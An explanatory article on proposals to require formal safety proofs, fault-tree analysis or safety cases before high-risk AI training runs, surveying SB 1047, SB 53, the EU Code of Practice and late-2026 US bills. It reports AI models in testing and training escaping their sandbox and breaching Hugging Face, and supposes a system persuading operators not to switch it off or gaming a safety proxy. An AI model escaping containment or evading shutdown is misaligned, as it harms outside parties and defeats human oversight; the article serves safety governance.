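# Requiring safety proofs or fault-tree analysis before high-risk AI training runs

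## What a training run, a safety proof and a fault tree are

AI developers make their most capable models in training runs, which are computations, often spread over many thousands of chips, that fit a model's internal numbers to data. Some proposals for governing AI would bar a developer from starting a high-risk run, meaning one above a legal threshold of computing power or expected capability, until the developer has shown that the run is safe. Two established methods could supply the evidence. Formal verification, which comes from computer science, uses mathematics to prove that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Fault-tree analysis, which comes from missile and nuclear engineering, traces one accident back to the failures that could cause it and usually estimates how likely they are. Engineers developed both methods for systems that, unlike large AI models, people had designed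 part by part.

### A frontier training run, in order

Before a training run, people write the training code, collect text and other data, set up a cluster of computers, and plan the size of the model and the order of the training stages. The model starts as a neural network with random weights. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that determine how the network behaves.

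In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model continues text well and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish tasks.

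Several further stages follow, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia describe such a sequence in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). After pretraining Nemotron 3.5 Super and training it to handle long inputs, they trained it on another 65.4 billion tokens, mostly software engineering material with a small share of agent traces (records of an AI system working through a task with tools). They had to test the model to learn what this "mid-training" had done, and found that it had lowered the score on very long inputs, so they added a repair stage of about 9 billion tokens. Mid-training can be far larger. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists four recent coding models that were mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and explains that one reason for the stage is that pretraining data usually contains almost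 no examples of agents at work.

Next the developer trains the model to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then uses reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes this cycle for a model meant to work as an agent. The current model reads files, calls tools, executes commands and observes the output. The system then computes a reward from the record of the attempt and updates the weights, and it occasionally runs an evaluation. The model acts inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment that has to resemble a real machine closely enough to run ordinary browsers, build tools and package managers. A model in RL is therefore already acting on software, and it is kept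 away from other people's computers only by containment, the software, hardware and network rules that limit what it can reach.

Throughout the run, the training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Developers can use them to restart after a hardware failure or to run experiments. The Nvidia team, for example, tested what mid-training had contributed by giving identical fine-tuning to a checkpoint from before that stage and one from after it. The difference was small under the team's standard test set-up. A checkpoint is also a convenient point to pause and decide whether to continue the run.

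Release is the last stage and usually follows a period of internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, when the company trains and tests models in sandboxes; internal deployment, when employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during research, because it is least certain then of the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend).

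### Formal verification: a small example

A function is a small, named piece of a program. One example is a function that adds up the numbers stored in an array, which is a row of L memory slots numbered from 0 to L − 1. The caller gives the function the array and a number n, which is supposed to be the array's length. The function sets a counter i to 0. As long as i is less than n, it reads slot i, adds the contents to a running total and raises i by one. Reading past the end of the array would be a bug useful to attackers, since the memory there may hold a password.

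The system is the code of this function. The specification, the precise statement of the property to be proved, is that 0 ≤ i < L whenever the function reads slot i. The proof also relies on the assumptions that n equals L, that no other program shortens the array while the function runs, and that the compiler and the chip carry out the code as written.

The proof relies on the claim that 0 ≤ i ≤ n each time the function is about to compare i with n. At the start i is 0, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at some later comparison. If the function goes on to read, then i is less than n, so 0 ≤ i < n = L and the read falls inside the array. Raising i by one then gives at most n, so the claim also holds at the next comparison. By induction it always holds. The proof covers arrays of every length, including lengths no tester would try. If the programmer had written "at most n" instead of "less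 than n", the proof would fail at the last pass through the loop, where the function would read slot n. A test could easily miss that error, because the memory just past the end of the array usually contains something and the program may keep running without reporting an error.

Anyone can check this proof by eye, but proofs about real software may be many thousands of lines long. People therefore write them in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before. A proof in that form is called a proof certificate. Whether a person or an AI produced it, a reviewer has to trust only the checker, the specification and the assumptions. The specification deserves the closest scrutiny, because a function that ignored its input and always returned zero would satisfy the one above.

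*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems. The array property concerns only what the function does inside the computer, but a property such as "no action of this system injures anyone" concerns what happens after the output leaves the computer. Proving it therefore requires a mathematical description of the environment, which the paper calls a world model, and the proof holds only for the environment as described. The paper also accepts a weaker guarantee, in the form of a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

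### Fault trees: a small example

The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1981, defines fault-tree analysis as a technique in which the analyst specifies one undesired state of a system and then looks for all the credible ways it could occur. This state is called the top event because it sits at the top of the diagram. Branches lead down from it through "gates" to basic failures that the analyst does not break down further.

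Suppose a traveller with an early train sets two alarms, one on a phone and one on a plug-in clock. The top event is "no alarm rings at five". It happens only if both the phone and the clock stay silent, so an AND gate joins those two events. The phone stays silent if its battery is flat, its sound is off, or the traveller set the wrong time. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. A second OR gate joins the causes of the clock's silence, which are a power cut and a wrong setting. The handbook gives a nuclear example of an AND gate, in which a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail.

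The inputs to an AND gate together cause the output, while the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output. For example, "the phone is silent because its battery is flat" describes one way for the phone to be silent. The handbook recommends checking a finished tree for OR gates whose inputs cause their output, since these are a sign that the tree is missing an AND gate.

In this example, a power cut in the evening stops the clock and may also leave the phone uncharged. If it does, both alarms fail from what engineers call a common cause. Because the alarms are not fully independent, the AND gate offers less protection than it appears to in the drawing.

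A fault tree is a qualitative model, but if each basic failure is assigned a probability, simple rules for the gates yield a probability for the top event. Each tree covers one top event and only the faults beneath it that the analyst judged credible, so it doesn't list everything that can go wrong. The choice of top event therefore matters a great deal. One that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific leaves out most of the system. For the Minuteman missile, engineers found that three trees (for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a "fault launch") were enough to cover the whole system.

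### How the two methods differ, and where a safety case comes in

A proof covers every case within its assumptions but gives no support outside them. A fault tree can include the failure of those assumptions, such as a compiler translating the code wrongly or a technician loading the wrong settings, as basic failures with estimated frequencies. But the estimates may be poor, and the total leaves out any failure nobody thought of. The two methods can therefore complement each other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

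Most current evidence about AI models comes from testing rather than from safety proofs or fault trees. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Tests can find faults, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They grant that extensive testing can support an estimate of a system's failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. If human drivers learn to bully such cars, the estimate may no longer hold.

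A safety case brings all this evidence together in one document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe enough" for the setting in which people will use it. The paper names four components. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, and the objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The arguments are claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those claims. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

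This definition prescribes no method, so one safety case can include both a proof and a fault tree. To support the claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training, for example, a developer might offer a proof that the network filter forwards no traffic to outside addresses, and a fault tree of the ways people or equipment could bypass the filter. The developer also has to explain why the two together are enough, a step that is sometimes missing from published sketches. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a sketch that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning to connect them. British nuclear regulation has used safety cases since 1965, and many other industries have adopted them, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work,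 even if most practitioners think they do.

### What exists before a run

Someone who must argue for the safety of a run that has not started can examine the following:

- The code, which includes the training program, the software that scores the model's attempts, and the containment.
- The data. For pretraining this is nearly complete in advance. For RL only the tasks and environments exist, because the model produces the records it learns from as the run proceeds.
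- The cluster, with its chips, its network connections and the rules on who may use it.
- The plan: the size of the model, the amount of computation, the order of the stages, and the points at which the developer will stop to test.
- Earlier and smaller models. These are open to any test one likes, but they are only indirect evidence about a larger successor.

Before a training run, the model's weights do not exist, and developers lack nearly everything they would want to know about what the model will be able to do and how it will tend to behave. A reactor, by contrast, has drawings before construction begins. Touzet and colleagues describe current models as "grown" from data and computing power, so that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic even after training. OpenAI was already training and testing its Astra models when it decided, on August 7, 2026, that they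 might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, the highest in its own scheme.

"Before the run" is also less definite than it sounds. An RL run starts from a checkpoint, so evaluators can test a complete set of weights on the first day, but they can't yet test the model that RL will produce.

### Why ask before the run and not only before release

A rule that applies only at release makes sense only if a model can do little harm before then, and events in 2026 made that hard to believe. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox through a software vulnerability and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that in September the company paused its frontier training because a model still in training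 had escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two incidents, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. At the time, the company was holding back its largest planned RL run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required safeguards as soon as a model reached the Critical level during development, whether or not the company meant to release it.

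There is also an engineering argument, which would apply even if no model ever escaped. The *Fault Tree Handbook* advises analysts to look for hazards as early in development as possible, when a safety requirement can still shape the design and prevent an expensive change later. Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that much of the AI literature treats the safety case as something to write when a finished model is about to be released. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes failed to crash. For an AI model, such decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

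The list above is an argument against this. The earlier a safety case is required, the less there is to examine, and a developer who has to write one about a model that does not exist may end up producing paperwork. Spreading the requirement over the run partly addresses this problem. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for "continuing" any frontier RL run. The developer can then update the safety case at each checkpoint with what it has learned about the model so far. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

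## What the proposed rules ask for, and at what stage

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor European Union law requires developers to prove that a training run is safe before starting it. Some proposals would delay a run until a regulator had approved a plan or the developer had assessed the risks, but they do not specify a formal proof or a fault tree as the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wants compulsory formal verification for the most capable systems, but it would require the proof after training and before release.

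Most other rules also apply their strictest requirement at release. They differ on whether a company's own use of a model counts as release, what brings a developer under the rule, and who judges the evidence.

### Proposals for permission to train

The most demanding scheme appeared on an internet forum in 2023 and never became a bill. It set two thresholds on the amount of computation in a run. State or international inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower one, the Frontier threshold. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at various points, using a fixed share of the computing budget, and could pause the run if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal. Runs above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, would be banned unless a supermajority of an expert board found the case for the safety mechanisms convincing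 and the representatives of the international parties then consented unanimously.

The scheme did not specify what a convincing case would contain. It called for standards of formal verification for training runs, and for standards for cybersecurity and determinism (whether repeating a computation gives exactly the same result), though by its own account most of these had yet to be written. It came close to making proof a condition of permission to train, but named no property that a developer would have to prove.

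The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, published in February 2025, sorts AI systems into tiers by how many of three traits they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, belongs in tier 1 because it is highly intelligent at one task but neither general nor autonomous. The institute placed OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2 because it was general and could reason at a human level.

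A tier 2 developer would only have to register with a national authority to train a system. Before releasing it, the developer would have to submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, much as nuclear operators do for meltdowns. The authorities in each country where people could use the system would then have to approve the assessment.

A system strong in all three traits falls into tier 3. The developer's national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training. Release would require formal verification that the system meets specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. The proof would also have to show that the system never resists being turned off. This assumes that someone can define "controllable" precisely enough to prove it. In tier 4, the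 institute would prohibit any system that takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, or more than 10²⁰ per second to run, until countries agree to lift the cap.

The institute requires the proof at release partly because of how it expects developers to obtain one. It suggests that AI systems may soon write ordinary code that does what a network has learned to do, along with a proof that the code meets its specification. Developers could then release the code instead of the network, since the institute doesn't expect them to prove much about a large neural network directly. This approach requires training the network before the proof can be produced. The unproved network would still exist inside the company, and the approved plan would be the only safeguard keeping it contained. The institute doesn't list what the plan must contain. It also doesn't define deployment, so it's unclear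 whether a company that used a tier 3 model only for its own research would need the proof.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, writes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that a guarantee should include both the probability of an event and a reason to believe that number. A developer who reported a one-in-a-million chance of escape, for example, would also have to explain where the figure came from. Aguirre applies this requirement to any system that acts autonomously and does not tie it to the start of training. He hopes formal proofs could bring the probability of failure close to zero. In 2025, he thought people could produce such proofs for quite short programs and simple properties, and he called extending them to AI itself very ambitious.

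In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues argue that anyone who develops high-risk AI, as well as anyone who deploys it, should have to present evidence that the activity keeps certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The technical evidence they discuss concerns the model's behaviour, its internal workings and the process that trained it. The operational evidence includes information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. A fault tree or a proof could support such a case, but the paper prescribes neither. Before a run, a developer could supply evidence on security and the planned training process, but would have to rely on earlier models for evidence on behaviour and internal workings.

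### SB 1047 and its "positive safety determination"

California came close to enacting a rule that applied before training started. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough computation to perform as well as a model of that size. Before training one, the developer would have had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone create a weapon capable of mass casualties, or cause at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

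The developer made this judgement itself and certified it to a new state office under penalty of perjury. The developer didn't need a proof or a calculated probability. For example, it could treat a planned model as safe if the model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than one already found safe and would have no greater general capability. This comparison works for a model that trails the frontier, but a developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no equally capable model to compare it with.

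A developer that did not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the weights from theft, could shut the model down fully, followed a written safety protocol and met several other conditions. It had to refrain from training only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite those precautions. The first text therefore worked more like an exemption than a licence, since developers who could show that a model would be harmless were excused from most of the duties.

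Legislators later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and then removed it. They also dropped the new state office and the threat of perjury, and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The version they passed in August 2024 still required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a means of full shutdown and a written safety protocol before training began, all of which an inspector could check before the weights existed. The developer no longer had to forecast what the model would be able to do before training it, but had to assess whether it could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

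Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected much more to how the bill selected models than to the idea of precautions before training. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting.

Later bills were milder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes a turn towards transparency that was partly a response to the fight over SB 1047. The main exception was New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but not their training.

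### The law in force

California's SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, took effect in January 2026. Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new American rules, lists the law's main duties for large developers as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but the company does not have to show anything about that run before starting it.

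Other states have added little that bears on training. Tam lists the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; annual independent compliance audits in Illinois from 2028; and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It also notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. A published framework lets a reviewer compare a company's conduct with its promises, but the company writes those promises itself.

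The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the notice can be due well before training ends. The notice does not have to show that the model is safe.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes much closer to the methods of safety engineering. Signing it is voluntary, but doing so gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories identify a model's systemic risks, write scenarios for them, and then carry out "systemic risk modelling", which traces the pathways that could lead to harm. They then estimate the probability and severity of the harm and compare the result with acceptance criteria set in advance. A fault tree would suit the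 modelling step well, but the Code does not prescribe one. It requires methods that are at least state of the art, and it accepts estimates in words such as "unlikely" as well as in figures.

The Code also applies during training. Signatories commit to continue developing a model, and to release or use it, only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They make lighter evaluations at chosen points along the way, such as when training has used a certain amount of computation. The full assessment and the report on it to the EU's AI Office are due before the model goes on the market. Among existing rules, the Code probably gives developers the best opportunity to submit a fault tree of a training run, although nothing would require them to finish the tree before the run began.

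### The American bills of late 2026

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order set up what the law firm Buchanan, in *AI Legislative Status*, calls a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. The White House has since gone somewhat further. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

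The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, is the oldest of the three main bills in Congress. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to publish information about their models, have plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents, and undergo review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill would not require them to do any of this before a training run.

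The July text did allow the government to stop a training run. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A safety case requires the developer to show that a run is safe, but under this power the government would have to find the danger first, and the run could continue until it did. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues judge it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

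Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues describe a licence to release a model and don't mention one to train it.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. This would cover internal use, which rules that begin at release miss, though the first test would still come after some training. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed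 unacceptably dangerous.

One clause could apply at an earlier stage. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If inputs include computing power, as one would expect, CAISI could limit the size of a run before it started. A developer would comply by staying under the limit, without having to provide evidence that the run is safe. In the press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", which is again a standard for release.

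Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. None of the three bills has passed either chamber. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful AI systems to be slowed or shut down after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "structured testing". The bill would therefore not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

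Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, would license companies rather than individual training runs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and federally approved before release. A chartered company could apparently train any system it chose.

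The clearest recent call for an assessment before training comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlines five principles for legislation. The first is a requirement to assess risks, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes as a mandatory assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. Under the fifth, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

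Amodei writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them very small with the right choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job. A company submitting a risk assessment under such a law would have to make that argument for its own training run. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay is voluntary, and no outside body decides when the company has done enough.

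Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject this approach and want a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI, which would apply to every developer, however strong its safety case.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Due before training | Due later | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 forum proposal, Horizon threshold | Total computation | Convincing case for the safety mechanisms | Oversight during the run | Expert supermajority and all international parties | Never adopted |
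| Future of Life Institute, tier 2 | Two strong traits out of three | Registration | Quantified limit on risk, before release | National authorities | Proposal |
| Future of Life Institute, tier 3 | All three traits strong | Approved safety and security plan | Formal verification, before release | National authorities | Proposal |
| Future of Life Institute, tier 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited | International agreement | Proposal |
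| SB 1047, first text | 10²⁶ operations or similar performance | Positive safety determination, or precautions | Further assessment after training | Developer, certifying to the state | Amended |
| SB 1047, as passed | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Security, shutdown ability, written protocol | Risk assessment before release or wider use | Developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No demonstration for the run | Published risk summary at release | Developer | In force |
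| EU Code of Practice | 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | No full assessment | Checks during development; full assessment before release | Developer, reporting to the AI Office | In use, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations (July text) | No demonstration reported | Risk plans and independent review | Commerce Department | Under revision |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | No demonstration reported | Approval before release | Commerce Department | Announced |
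| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Possible limits on inputs | Government tests before internal use and release | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's outline | Advanced models | Risk assessment | Testing by agencies or licensed third parties | Government, with power to block | Proposal |

### Knowing in advance that a rule applies

A rule that applies at the start of training needs a trigger that the developer can check beforehand. The amount of computation works because the developer has to plan the size of a run to reserve the chips. It is a crude measure of danger, as Newsom pointed out in his veto message, but a company and a regulator can agree on it in advance.

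Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which operations count. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later gives it a reinforcement learning run of 2 × 10²⁵. SB 53 adds the stages together, so the second run would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the 10²⁶ threshold. The 2023 forum proposal also counted the computation behind any model that had generated some of the training data, so a small run could cross the threshold on its first day if its data came from a very large model. The proposal weighted operations by numerical precision, counting a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7 of an 8-bit one. It also provided for an expert board to lower the thresholds quickly when someone found a way to train equally capable models with less computation.

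Capability is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to use as a trigger before the run, as the institute's tiers show. The OpenAI models that escaped their sandbox in July 2026 acted at length without supervision, so they would probably count as strong in autonomy as well as in the two traits that already put o3 in tier 2. That would make them tier 3 systems, which require an approved plan before training. But a developer who expects a tier 2 model might only register the run, then discover the third trait halfway through. The institute does not explain what should happen then. A regulator could require the developer to stop at the next checkpoint and submit the plan, or could make developers plan for the highest tier the model might plausibly reach.

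Revenue is the weakest of the triggers. The Kill Switch Act would apply only if a system had earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such limits spare small firms the paperwork, but they would also exempt a well-funded new company during its first large training run, when it has investors and chips but hardly any customers.

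## Writing down the property to be proved

The Future of Life Institute wants developers of the most dangerous AI systems to prove, among other things, that a system never resists being turned off. To prove this, someone must first define the requirement mathematically. The proof's usefulness depends on that definition, because a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions but not that the definitions cover the danger. If "resisting" means only disabling the off switch, a system that persuades its operators not to use the switch can still meet the requirement.

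Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a proof that they meet agreed safety standards. Making such a program means discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and finding the proof. They expect AI to do most of this work, but they want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. They want "provable" to mean that the harm is impossible under the laws of physics, which is a much harder standard to meet than persuading a judge (Tegmark, 2023, *Provably Safe AI*). How close a proof can come to that standard depends on whether it concerns code, outputs or effects on the world.

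### Code, outputs and effects

The property in the array example, that a function never reads past the end of its memory, concerns code, so stating it takes little more than an exact definition of the programming language. No method can determine whether such properties hold for every possible program, but engineers can write a particular program so that a proof is manageable. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in would not violate that specification.

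A property of outputs might be that no reply from a model contains any sequence on a given list. Writing this down requires the list and an exact rule for what counts as a match. It doesn't require a description of the outside world because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, the property relates only inputs to outputs. A developer can make it true even of a model that nobody understands by placing a small filter after the model and proving the filter correct. But the model could avoid a match by translating a forbidden text or splitting it over two replies. The developer could instead have a second neural network judge whether each reply is harmful, but the proof would then cover only that network's judgments, which may be wrong.

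People usually care about a property of the system's effects, such as that none of its actions leads to large-scale harm. Besides a world model, specifying this property requires a definition of harm and an account of causation. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI system advises a hospital to postpone an operation and the patient gets worse. Whether this counts as harm depends on the default, which could be the patient's health that morning or the usual result of the operation. The definition also requires a number for how good each outcome is. Dalrymple and colleagues present it as a starting point and call applying it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

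Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a proxy that is easier to measure and usually accompanies harm. But a capable system that optimises against the proxy may find cases where harm occurs without it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. For example, nobody can formally define what it means for a car's neural network to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but developers can specify that the car must not hit anything.

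For a training run, a code property might be that the network filter forwards no traffic to outside addresses. An output property might be that no command the model sends to its tools is on a forbidden list. An effect property might be that the run harms nobody outside the company. A developer has a realistic chance of proving the code property before the run starts, but the proposed laws mostly address effects.

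### Guaranteed Safe AI and its levels

Dalrymple and colleagues designed their framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, mainly for properties of effects. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces the guarantee. In the formal version, the AI system is a policy, a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the score falls in a permitted range.

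The world model returns a set of distributions because not all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. A single distribution is enough for a component with a known failure rate. When nobody can assign probabilities to a person's behaviour, the model lists the possible behaviours and the verifier has to check the specification against each one. The framework also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

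If M is the set of world models that the developer considers possible, a typical claim has this form:

For every m in M, P_m(harm within time T, given π) ≤ δ.

This is a statement about the models. To get a statement about the world, a reviewer has to allow for the probability η that reality lies outside M, and assume the worst in that case:

P(harm within time T) ≤ δ + η.

The terms come from different places:

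- π is the system's actual behaviour. Nobody knows it before training, so a proof at that stage must either hold for every possible π or rely on a filter that blocks unsafe actions.
- M is assumed. Experts can examine it and data can count against it, but the proof takes it as given.
- "Harm" and T are choices. The developer or the regulator has to define the one and set the other.
- δ is the only term that the verifier establishes, and it does so relative to all the others.
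- η is a matter of judgement, and no proof carried out within M can supply it.

A small η per step can grow large over a long period. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a policy proved safe relative to that model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million per year. A system that takes a million steps a year would need an ε of about one in ten trillion to meet that limit, and confirming such an ε by testing alone would take trillions of steps without an error.

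One response is to shorten T. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, suggests verifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In a training run, the developer could renew the guarantee at each checkpoint.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

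| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts | 4: models proved consistent with physical law; 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | 1: human judges use their intuition; 2: an AI system interprets rules in ordinary language | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logical rules in which neural networks supply some concepts | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
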